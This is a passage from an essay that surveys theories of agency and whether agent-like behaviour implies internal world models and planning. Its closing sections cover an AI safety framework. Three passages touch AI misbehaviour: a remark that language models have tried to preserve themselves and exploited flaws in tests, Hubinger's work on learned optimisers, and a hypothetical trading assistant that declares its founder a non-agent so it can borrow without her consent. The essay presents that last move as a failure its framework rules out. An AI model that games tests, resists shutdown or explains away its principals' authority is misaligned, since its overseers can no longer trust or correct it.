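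The two brains probably have different policies despite their equal scores, because the successful animats used a variety of strategies. In this respect the experiment is weaker than the corridor example. But Albantakis also notes that a network without feedback could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. One way to build it is to give every time step its own copy of the elements. For a fall of 36 steps, 36 pairs of elements could replace the two that feed back to each other, with some extra wiring to connect the right pair to the motors. This brain would make the same moves with at least 72 internal elements instead of two, and its Φ would be zero.

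The brain with 72 elements is more complex if complexity means the number of parts, but less complex if it means Φ, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as a kind of complexity measure. Whether internal complexity is a sign of agency therefore depends partly on how complexity is defined. Φ is a quantity that depends on how the parts are connected, and adding parts does not necessarily raise it.

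Animats evolved more integrated brains when their task was harder. The hardest task was to catch blocks of widths three and six and avoid those of widths four and five, which requires a memory of at least three time steps. Four elements without feedback can hold only a short history. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, explain that integrated brains fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. This is good evidence that integration is useful when parts are scarce, but not that it makes something an agent. Albantakis herself treats integration as necessary but not sufficient for having goals of one's own.

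### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also propose only a necessary condition. They sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into a response R, with some random noise ε:

| Class | Formula | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| I | R = αI + ε | Scales the input, without memory |
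| II | R = T[I] + ε | Transforms the input by a fixed rule T, which may use memory |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | Changes its rule in the light of its own responses |

In a Class I system, anyone who knows α can recover the input from the response, apart from the noise. In a Class III system, G computes the next rule from the current rule and the latest response. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents.

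They illustrate the classes with simulated devices. A switch stands in for a thermostat. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier, represents Class II. For Class III, they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity. They then plot each device's response to an input that rises and falls. The switch produces two fixed groups of points, one for each setting. The memristor traces the same loop repeatedly, because the same voltage gives a different current when the voltage is rising than when it is falling. The adaptive memristor's loop drifts over time. People wouldn't call this component an agent just because its loop drifts, so the condition is at most necessary for agency, not sufficient.

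Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently, putting them in Class I but also listing a common on/off type under Class II. By their own definitions, Class II fits better, because one cannot tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 5°C or 15°C.

A changing rule is also hard to distinguish from a fixed rule with memory. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a stored number, initially 1, and halves that number after any response above 10. If it receives 12 three times, it responds with 12, 6 and 6. The device is in Class III if we say its rule changed from "multiply by 1" to "multiply by ½", but in Class II if we say it followed one fixed rule and only its memory changed. The same choice arises for every system that fits the Class III formula with a fixed G, including the adaptive memristor.

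In Kagan and colleagues' account, an observer has to decide what counts as a rule and what counts as memory. This is a problem because they want agency to be an objective feature of a system and reject Abel and colleagues' view that it depends on an observer's frame. Kagan and colleagues' tests also use only inputs and outputs, so two systems with the same policy would get the same results, even though they criticise definitions that rely on behaviour.

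### Existing and making a difference

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) distinguishes "agenthood", whether an agent exists, from "agency", whether it makes a difference to the world. "Agenthood" here is therefore narrower than agent status in the usual sense. The "six birds" are six processes that, according to Tsiokos, give rise to stable large-scale objects.

Tsiokos tests the distinction on a simulated object that moves around a ring, can be damaged, and has a budget for moving and repairs. To exist as an agent, the object must be able to keep itself going. Tsiokos therefore looks for a set of safe states in which the object always has enough budget for some action that is certain to keep it in the set. In one comparison, this set contained 64 states when repair was available and none when it wasn't.

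Making a difference has a separate measure, called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that a choice of actions can carry about the outcome. A perfectly reliable choice between left and right has an empowerment of 1 bit. If each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time, the figure is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

In the ring simulation, making the object more skilful raised the typical figure from 0.73 to 1.34 bits over two moves.

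Two cases where empowerment should be zero help guard against false positives. In the first, the system has only one possible action, however much it moves. The hurricane can flatten a town, but it has no alternatives to choose from. In the second, something outside the system controls it, as when a central timer switches a street lamp on and off. An observer who mistakes the timer's setting for the lamp's own choice will credit the lamp with 1 bit of control over the street's brightness. The figure is zero once the observer treats the timer as part of the surroundings. Tsiokos gets the same two numbers in a toy version of this mistake.

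These checks are useful, but they don't test how a system chooses. From the middle square of the corridor, three moves lead to three different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, whether a planner or a table selects the move. Tsiokos also takes the list of possible actions as given, accepts that the results depend on the chosen description, and makes no claims about goals or real organisms.

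### Different materials, different organisations

The accounts lead to different verdicts on the same three systems. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred by applying an account's condition to a case that is not settled in its source.

| Account | Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues; Barandiaran and Almendros | Produces itself and regulates its interactions by its own norms | Not an agent* | Agent | Not an agent |
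| Albantakis | Has parts that all constrain one another (necessary only) | Fails if its switch has no internal feedback* | Probably passes* | Depends on the hardware* |
| Kagan and colleagues | Changes its own rule (necessary only) | Fails | Passes if it adjusts its own sensitivity* | Depends on what counts as its rule* |
| Tsiokos | Can maintain itself and make a difference | Does not maintain itself* | Probably passes* | Does not maintain itself* |

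The language model's result under integrated information theory depends on hardware, because the theory is about physical parts and the same program could run on chips with different wiring. The thermostat is less simple than the table suggests, because the switch controls the heater, the heater warms the room, and the room's temperature moves the switch. The theory treats the most integrated set of parts as the system, which might include the room.

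A common objection to all such accounts is that different physical systems can have the same mental state or capacity (multiple realisability). In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong accuses accounts based on internal structure of chauvinism because they favour the structures we already know. Excluding an unfamiliar structure would require a reason to think that it could not support agency. Block uses the example of Martians to make the same point about intelligence.

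The objection has little force if it targets a requirement for particular materials, since few of these authors impose one. Kagan and colleagues explicitly want the same test for brains and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is not restricted to living organisms, so a robot that built and repaired itself might qualify. They also allow norms that come from habits instead of metabolism. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. An account of agency has to allow for more than metabolic norms, because people on hunger strike are clearly agents even though they act against the needs of their bodies.

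The objection is stronger when applied to organisation itself. A Martian could trade, argue and keep promises even though its brain had no feedback between its parts. Albantakis's condition implies that this Martian has no goals of its own. Someone who thinks agency depends on organisation can accept this, but it will seem arbitrary to anyone who regards feedback as just a way to save parts.

### Did the verdicts come first?

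Wong also says that researchers usually arrive at a favoured structure by picking systems they take to be clear examples of agents, studying how these work, and generalising. The result depends heavily on the examples. Philosophers who start from healthy adults tend to require reason, physiologists who start from animals look for central control of the body, and enactivists who start from cells require self-maintenance. If the examples determine the structure, it can't independently confirm that they are agents.

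Barandiaran and colleagues consider whether their three conditions are just an ad hoc list that fits our intuitions. They reply that all three have a common source in the way a cell is organised. The cell's chemistry produces its boundary, makes some things good or bad for it, and forces it to act to survive. This is a good answer to the charge that the list is ad hoc, but it doesn't show that the list describes agency. Their argument that the conditions are sufficient appeals to intuition again, because it relies on the difficulty of imagining something that meets them and isn't an agent. Kagan and colleagues likewise cite the common intuition that thermostats are not agents, and then propose a hierarchy with thermostats at the bottom.

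An account of agency can reasonably start from familiar examples. Chemists began with samples that people called gold and discovered what most of them were made of. Because that composition explained the metal's weight, melting point and reactions, they could then reject the original samples that lacked it. An account of agency could likewise justify rejecting some of its original examples if the organisation it describes explained why some systems behave as agents do and others don't.

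The animat studies come closest to this. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues predicted that harder tasks would produce more integrated brains, and the simulations confirmed it. But someone who thinks agency is only a matter of behaviour could accept this result, since it concerns which brains evolve when their size is limited.

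## When does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

If only systems with a certain internal structure could behave as agents do, behaviour would be sound evidence of agency, even for someone who thinks agency consists in that structure. The table reader in the corridor behaves like an agent without that structure, but the corridor is an easy task, and a harder task might allow fewer ways to succeed.

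In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans, actions or other options for ones that score well on some objective. They illustrate the difference between behaviour and structure with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser because it runs no such search. Its designer did the optimising, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives.

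Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in neural networks. Training searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well, so the training process is an optimiser. The finished network might be like the bottle cap, or it might be an optimiser itself. *Behavior versus structure*, a short introduction to research on this problem, explains that the difference matters in practice because an agent's structure ensures that a system will behave like an agent in new situations, while agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not.

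### An agent somewhere in the history

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The *Agent-Structure Problem* page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, usually including some kind of search.

Garrabrant did not accept Block's lookup machine as a counterexample, though it looks like an obvious one. Perhaps the only way to produce such a table is to search for it with something agent-like. He therefore suggested looking for the agent in three places: the program itself, its causal history, and the process that brought it to somebody's attention. The third covers a program that prints every possible table, because somebody would have to pick out the one that behaves brilliantly.

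The corridor's table reader fits this suggestion if a planner filled in its table, and the bottle cap fits because it had a designer. But then agent-like behaviour is only evidence that there was an agent somewhere, which may not be the system we are observing. The suggestion also stretches the idea of an agent. Some wasps repeat a fixed routine whenever they meet the same stimulus. To find an agent behind that routine, we would have to count evolution as one, with generations of ancestral wasps serving as its world model and its search.

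In his 2022 version of the problem, John Wentworth asked for a proof that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The robustness condition excludes systems such as a virus, which can steer a whole population towards coughing without planning anything but fails once people become immune. The model and the search must be separate parts of the system, with the search taking in a problem and producing a plan. Wentworth would not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had them.

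Real systems may not store a single best model of the world and plan from it. A program could instead make a few guesses about the world, use them to improve its plan slightly, and repeat this with new guesses. Its plan could end up as good as one made from a single best model. A proof that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure would have to allow for such programs or show that they waste too much computation to compete.

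### What a proof would have to specify

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) lists what such a theorem would need. The first is a definition of agent structure. Altair's working definition has three parts: a world model that changes with new observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results. The theorem also needs a class of environments, a class of policies and a measure of performance. One could then run every policy in every environment, discard the policies that perform badly, and ask how much agent structure the remaining ones have.

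The environments have to be varied, or a simple trick will do well in all of them. In a maze without loops, for example, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the exit.

The policies also need a limit on their length, because for every policy that performs well, some lookup table performs equally well. These tables grow so fast with time that a length limit soon excludes them. Any shorter program with the same behaviour must be a compressed form of the table, and Altair hopes that good compression requires agent structure.

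In the corridor, a limit on length is not enough. A third program could follow the rule "go right if the target's number is higher, left if it is lower, and otherwise stay". It never considers an alternative move or predicts a result, and it stays the same length however long the corridor becomes. Because it is shorter than the planner, any limit that allows the planner also allows this rule. Only a more varied set of environments, such as mazes where the route sometimes leads away from the target, would distinguish it from the planner.

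Altair would like a formula that takes a policy's length, running time and performance and gives the least agent structure it could have. Ideally, this minimum would rise towards full agent structure as policies ran for longer, performed better and faced a tighter limit on length. Altair keeps that limit at or above the length of a genuine agent, because no ten-line program will do well at everything. This is not yet a conjecture, since most of the terms have no exact definition. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

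### Is every good regulator a model?

The best-known theorem in this area is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if it minimised the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much the outcome varies. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always responds to the same state in the same way.

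The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, leading to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes more predictable. If two outcomes are equally common, for example, their entropy is 1 bit, and a shift to 60% and 40% lowers it to 0.97 bits. A regulator that mixes responses in this way is therefore not among the most successful. If the responses lead to the same outcome, mixing them doesn't change the entropy but adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest regulator doesn't do it.

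Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each state, a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator. But the theorem allows the rule to give the same response to every state. For example, a bottle may be upright, tilted or upside down, and a cap that stays on in all three positions always keeps the water in. The outcome then has zero entropy, which no regulator could improve on, so the cap counts as a model of the bottle by Conant and Ashby's definition.

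*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extends the result to regulators that can't see the whole system. Suppose a regulator sees a gauge but not the boiler behind it. If two readings imply the same probabilities for the boiler's possible states, the simplest of the best regulators responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it had worked out those probabilities and ignored everything else about the reading. Harwood stresses that this theorem, like the original, describes the regulator's behaviour and not its internal workings. A table listing a response for each gauge reading would therefore satisfy it.

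Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that many systems perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. They prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They add that this interpretation is optional.

The internal model principle in control engineering, summarised in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), does restrict what is inside a system. Under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency, which is real structure but much simpler than a planner.

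Wentworth's earlier *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives different conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information about the system before its task is set, and can keep only a summary. If it might face enough different tasks, the summary has to preserve everything the information reveals about the system that could matter. The bottle cap is no longer a counterexample, because it is good at only one task.

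### Reading a world model from a policy

Later theorems also require a system to do well in many different situations. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that if an agent makes good decisions even after somebody changes how its environment works, those decisions reveal what causes what in it.

Here is a simple case. In a simulated world, storms occur on 30% of days, and an agent bets each day on whether there will be one. An experimenter announces that she will trigger a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of a storm is then

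q + (1 − q) × 0.3

This passes one half when q is 2/7, or about 29%, so a perfect agent switches from betting against a storm to betting on one at that point. Someone who saw only where the agent switched could work out that storms normally occur on 30% of days. The experimenter can then force the barometer to a low reading and repeat the test. If the agent still switches at 2/7, its policy reflects that a low reading does not cause storms, however well it normally predicts them.

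Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, a perfect agent's choices after such changes determine the causal structure of everything that affects its score, including the probabilities. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the recovered structure may omit some weak causal links.

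The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very wide range of changes without retraining, though it is allowed to know what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, just as a bet on the weather does not affect the weather. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

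Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot two ways to succeed over ten pushes. It can commit to having the door open at most r times, or to having it open more than r times. The robot's first action shows which it has chosen.

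If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of coming true, so a perfect robot chooses that. If r is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From this switch between 6 and 7, the researcher can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, without the robot having to state a probability. With 1,000 pushes, she could find the figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

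The theorem applies to imperfect agents as well. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is ½ and the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent could, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 101 steps and at most 0.01 for goals with 10,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must encode an accurate model of its environment.

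Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can see its full state, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step. To get through the door on the next move, the robot has to rank pushing above pulling, but it doesn't have to estimate how often either works.

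In an experiment, the researchers trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. They could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Why a world model is not yet an agent

The method for extracting the model uses only the agent's policy. If somebody copied the robot's choices for every goal and every history into a table, the method would extract the same model from the table. Richens and colleagues therefore use "contain" in an informational sense, meaning that anyone with the complete policy could work out how the environment behaves. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians,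 adds that the theorem leaves open whether the model is represented inside the agent at all.

A system that uses a world model may still lack the rest of Altair's structure. Richens and Everitt describe a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. This is much stronger evidence of a world model than good predictions alone. But the network learned which moves were legal, not how to win, so there is no need to suppose that it had the goal of reaching a particular result.

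In the theorems about general agents, someone outside the system supplies the goal, and the method depends on knowing what that goal is. A policy alone fits many goals, and *Math for AI safety* points out that it also fits many pairings of a goal with a world model. For example, a robot that chooses "at most 7" may believe the door opens 70% of the time and be trying to succeed, or believe it opens 90% of the time and be trying to fail.

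### What a competent system has to remember

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that make some random choices and can't observe their whole environment. It also shows that even agents with a narrower range of abilities encode enough information to recover a world model.

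*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result about memory that requires good performance only on average. For example, a system might see a red or a green light, each half the time, and then walk down a passage to a junction that always looks the same. The chance of food on the left is 90% after red and 10% after green. At the junction, the system must bet on whether there is food on the left.

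If its memory at the junction is the same after both lights, it must bet in the same way after both. Whatever it does, it will be right half the time on average, while a system that remembers the light can be right 90% of the time. Its shortfall, which Nayebi calls normalised regret, is

1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 4/9, or about 44%

Any system with a smaller average shortfall must therefore retain some trace of the light as it moves down the passage. Nayebi proves more generally that a system that performs well enough must distinguish between past events whenever they call for clearly different bets.

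This tells us something about the inside of a system, because a system with no memory can't pass the test. But a lookup table keyed on the whole history can. The theorem determines which distinctions a system has to preserve, but not how it stores or uses them. The same is true of a result that Nayebi calls informational modularity. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the system's memory must keep the distinctions that each group needs, but it doesn't have to keep them in separate parts.

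Nayebi also emphasises that what a system has to remember depends on the tasks. If the food were equally likely to be on the left after either light, a perfect system could forget which light it had seen. Two nearly perfect systems that remember only what the same tasks require must group possible histories in the same way, though they may encode those groups differently. This result perhaps comes closest of these theorems to deriving a particular structure from behaviour, but it needs the extra assumption that neither system remembers anything superfluous.

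### Looking for a map and a plan

The theorems don't determine a system's internal arrangement, so researchers have to look inside real systems. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model. They first tested its behaviour on grids of five sizes and six wall densities, running it ten times on each of ten random grids for every combination of size and density.

The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 78.7% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Walls made a bigger difference than size, as every move was optimal on grids with no inner walls but only 66.6% were in mazes. The researchers also reflected and rotated the grids, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as usually going right.

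The model behaved less consistently when the grid contained a distraction. Arghal and colleagues gave it two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, something besides the goal in the prompt was also guiding its moves, and its "values" were not a neat, separate component.

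Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%, so the information is present but takes some computation to extract. Probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its next move.

The next move became easier to recover at the same time. A probe predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. To test whether the model had planned further ahead, the researchers had probes predict ten moves at once, so that a probe couldn't use its first predictions to guess the later ones. Before the reasoning, the best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Larger probes did not always do better, which suggests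 the probes were not simply solving the grid themselves.

Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a shortest route on an open grid never needs more than two of the four directions. Guessing between those two would get all five moves right about 3% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the model represented a general direction than that it had computed a route.

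One would expect to find a coarse map and a next move in a planner, but also in a system that just heads towards the goal. The model did worst on mazes, which are the best test for telling the two apart because the right route often starts by leading away from the goal.

### Language models as tables of small programs

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that language models are capable without having much agent structure. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost uncontrollable, but the models did not seem to behave that way.

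The post's explanation is that a language model stores a huge number of small programs, or circuits, which overlap in the same network. Each circuit is shallow (it takes few steps) because the model produces each token, a word or part of a word, by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Another shallow process selects circuits that suit the text so far, and circuits can use each other's outputs as inputs. The model is like a lookup table whose entries are small programs instead of finished answers.

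As evidence, the post mentions that models facing a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to develop a more complicated one. When models tried to preserve themselves, or got high scores by exploiting flaws in a test, their actions looked opportunistic rather than part of larger plans. These are informal impressions, and the author calls some of the conclusions speculative.

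If the post is right, language models are a problem for Altair's proposal. They can reuse the same circuits in many combinations, which makes them vastly smaller than a table of complete answers. A limit on length that excluded such tables might not exclude language models.

Several replies to the post accept much of this description but deny that it rules out agency. One disputes the post's claim that a model's memory is bottlenecked because it passes on its reasoning one token at a time, with only about ten bits per token. Later steps can also read internal results from earlier ones directly, through the network's attention mechanism. These results carry far more than ten bits, although they can only feed into higher layers, which limits how far they can be passed along.

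Other replies compare the model with a human brain, which also relies heavily on quick heuristics and has a limited short-term memory. Even if crude mechanisms produce each thought, the thoughts may add up to careful reasoning. Another reply is that enough simple circuits, combined in the right way, can form any program. The gates in a computer chip are even shallower than the circuits in the post, yet a chip can run a chess program that searches through millions of positions.

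The author acknowledges that long chains of written reasoning complicate the post's account. If a network has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before, the last token can depend on up to 100,000 successive layers of computation. The author ends up describing language models as 55% agents and 45% "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for programs that merely recombine text.

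A system whose circuits are each shallow may therefore still search as a whole. For example, a model may write down three routes, estimate the length of each and choose the shortest. If its choice depends on that comparison, the system has searched through possible plans in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if no single pass through the network did. Researchers could test this by changing one of the estimates and seeing whether the model chooses a different route.

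## What does it mean for agent status to be fixed by structural necessity?

In *Agenthood as a Fixed Point*, McFadzean examines the system that judges whether something is an agent, and what that system would lose by denying that it is one. Researchers who look for a world model or a search process instead examine the system being judged.

The study notes on the Axionic series are by morningstar-daemon, whose *Axionic Agency Research* identifies its author as an AI studying the framework. The index to the notes, *Axionic Papers*, describes them as interpretations and refers readers to the Axionic Agency Lab for the authoritative texts, so the notes' formulas and phrases may differ from McFadzean's own. Several papers in the series name ChatGPT 5.2 as McFadzean's co-author. The fixed-point paper existed by 20 December 2025, when morningstar-daemon's *Explaining Axionic Alignment IV* (2025)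 listed its result with five others.

### How a cleverer system could disown its makers

Suppose the founder of a small investment firm sets up an AI assistant to manage the firm's money, on condition that it never borrows without her consent. Later versions forecast markets much better than she does and can predict most of her decisions. One version concludes that she is a bundle of heuristics and not an agent. Since only agents can give or withhold consent, it interprets the rule as no longer requiring anyone's consent, and it borrows.

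According to morningstar-daemon's *IV.6 — Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*, McFadzean thinks every sufficiently reflective system faces this temptation. A system could dismiss its earlier versions in the same way, as too incoherent for their promises to bind it.

McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 call such moves "laundering", because the system keeps a constraint in name and escapes it in practice. morningstar-daemon's *Structural Alignment II — Notes* matches six excuses with six constraints that would rule them out:

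| Excuse | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "I was only pretending." | Kernel Non-Simulability |
| "My successor did it." | Delegation Invariance |
| "I didn't see the risk." | Epistemic Integrity |
| "It was an accident." | Responsibility Attribution |
| "They agreed." | Adversarially Robust Consent |
| "You're not a real agent." | Agenthood as a Fixed Point |

The other constraints depend on the last one. Delegation Invariance, for example, concerns systems that build or become their own successors. In morningstar-daemon's *IV.2 — Delegation Invariance Theorem (DIT)*, a system can coherently endorse a successor only if all its commitments remain satisfied after the handover. The rule applies again at each later handover, so the fifth version of the assistant must still keep the first version's promise about borrowing. The assistant can't endorse a successor unless it can establish that the successor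 will keep that promise. But this achieves little if the fifth version may decide that the founder was never something that could be owed a promise.

McFadzean considers four ways of defining an agent and argues that each would let a successor revoke somebody's status when it suited. One is a threshold of competence. Suppose an agent is anyone who forecasts the market correctly at least 55% of the time, and the founder manages 58%. A successor that manages 80% can raise the threshold to 70%, and the founder stops being an agent although she forecasts as well as ever. A threshold of intelligence has the same weakness. If agents are defined by material or origin, the successor can pick a category that excludes her, such as "systems that run on silicon".

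The assistant might game a test of behavioural appearance by sending the founder only yes-or-no questions and then citing her one-word answers as evidence that she merely responds to prompts.

In McFadzean's view, a system that disowns its makers loses any coherent notion of who authorised it or who is responsible for what it does. McFadzean does not regard this mistake as a moral one.

### The fixed-point definition

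The definition in the notes reads:

x is an agent at state s iff ¬Agent(s, x) ⇒ ¬RC(s)

Here s is the state of the judging system, including its models and commitments, and "iff" means "if and only if". "Agent" appears on both sides, but morningstar-daemon explains the right-hand side as a refusal to treat x as an agent. RC(s) means that the system is reflectively coherent in state s, which means it can endorse its future choices without undermining its basis for endorsing them. In words, x is an agent for a system if refusing to treat x as one would make the system incoherent.

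The series uses the abbreviation RC for two terms. In the notes on the fixed-point paper, it stands for reflective coherence. In morningstar-daemon's *IV.1 — Kernel Non-Simulability (KNS)*, it stands for reflective closure, which is the ability to use a binding endorsement to choose how to continue, while remaining able to choose again. The glossary, morningstar-daemon's *Axionic Agency — Key Concepts*, restates the fixed-point definition in terms of closure, so McFadzean seems to use both names for one condition.

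In mathematics, a fixed point is something an operation leaves unchanged, as squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Here the operation is roughly reflection, in which a system improves its models, reviews the list of things it treats as agents, and removes any it can do without. Something stays on the list through every revision if removing it would destroy the coherence the system needs to revise anything. The definition doesn't specify this operation, but McFadzean similarly summarises agenthood as "whatever must be included for the system to remain reflectively coherent".

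McFadzean claims that agent status defined in this way has two properties. The first is that it does not change when the judging system acquires better models. The argument relies on Epistemic Integrity, the constraint that a coherent system can't endorse making its own models substantially worse when much is at stake. The reasoning seems to be that coherence already requires good models, so acquiring better ones can't release a system from coherence's other requirements. The assistant may discover exactly which heuristics the founder's brain uses, but she still authorised the assistant.

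The second property is non-extensionality, in the strong sense that reflective necessity alone determines agent status. Suppose the founder's only contact with the assistant is a monthly email, sent on the first, containing the word "continue". A calendar program sends the assistant the same word on the second of each month. The assistant can predict both emails perfectly from the date, and the two senders' observed behaviour differs only by a day. But the founder's email renews the assistant's permission to trade, while the program's email has no effect. The assistant loses its grounds for trading if it refuses to treat the founder as an agent, but it loses nothing by refusing to treat the program as one, even if the program runs on an enormously complicated computer.

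### The founder and the rival trader

The assistant also has to deal with a trader at another firm who tries to buy whatever the assistant is about to buy. This rival has never authorised the assistant to do anything, but Epistemic Integrity may still require the assistant to model the rival as an agent to predict the rival's behaviour.

The formal version in morningstar-daemon's *IV.3 — Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)* uses a strictly proper scoring rule. This is a way of marking forecasts under which forecasters can expect the best mark only if they state their honest probabilities. A model M is acceptable in state s if

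Score(M) ≥ BestScore(s) − κ(Stakes(s))

BestScore is the score of the best model available to the system, and κ is a tolerance that shrinks as the stakes rise. One such rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose a model of the rival as someone trying to make money gives a probability of 0.8 to each thing the rival does, while a model that treats the rival's orders as coin tosses gives 0.5. Their scores are −0.22 and −0.69, a difference of 0.47. If the tolerance is 0.6 for trades worth a few dollars, the assistant may use the coin-toss model for those, but if it is 0.1 for trades that could ruin the firm, the assistant has to treat the rival as an agent. Deleting the better model would not remove this requirement, because any model that the system could easily rebuild still counts as available.

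This makes the rival an epistemic agent, provided that no model without goals predicts its behaviour equally well. The assistant has to predict the rival's objections to a trade, but the rival's wishes have no authority over the assistant.

The founder's status has a different basis. The assistant's authority to trade comes from its authorization lineage, a chain made up of acts of creation, endorsement, delegation and consent. The founder created the assistant and delegated the trading to it, and the firm's clients consented to its handling their money. McFadzean calls somebody presupposed for authorization if denying their agency would break this chain:

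PresupposedForAuthorization(s, x) := (¬Agent(s, x) ⇒ ¬ValidAuthorizationLineage(s))

The founder meets this condition because a bundle of heuristics cannot authorise anyone to trade. The rival doesn't, because the assistant would still have permission to trade if the rival turned out to be a simple machine.

An agent in the lineage is sovereign, and the main theorem, which McFadzean calls No Asymmetric Sovereignty Denial, is:

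Agent(s, x) ∧ PresupposedForAuthorization(s, x) ⇒ Sovereign(s, x)

In the proof sketch as applied to the founder, the assistant justifies its trading by her authorisation, and so relies on her being an agent. If it accepts that she is an agent but denies her any standing, it uses her agency to support its own authority and otherwise disregards it. McFadzean holds that this breaks the lineage on which the assistant's reflective closure depends, so a coherent assistant has to recognise her as sovereign. The argument depends mostly on the premise that a system without a valid lineage cannot be coherent.

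| | What the assistant loses by denying agency | Status for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | The basis of its own authority | Sovereign agent |
| Rival trader | Accurate predictions when much is at stake | Epistemic agent |
| Calendar program | Nothing | Not an agent |

These verdicts hold only for this assistant. If the rival also has an AI system, the rival may be sovereign for that system and the founder only an epistemic agent. The assistant's earlier versions are sovereign for it if they endorsed the versions that followed, even if they now look crude. The glossary defines a sovereign agent differently, as one whose actions do not simply serve another system's objectives.

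A sovereign need not be good or competent. If the founder tells the assistant to defraud its clients, she keeps her place in the lineage. *Structural Alignment II* accepts this consequence: "If the root of authorization is destructive, the system will be faithfully destructive." McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 treat the choice of who holds authority as a problem of governance, separate from whether a system is faithful to that authority.

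### Commitments that a system cannot fake
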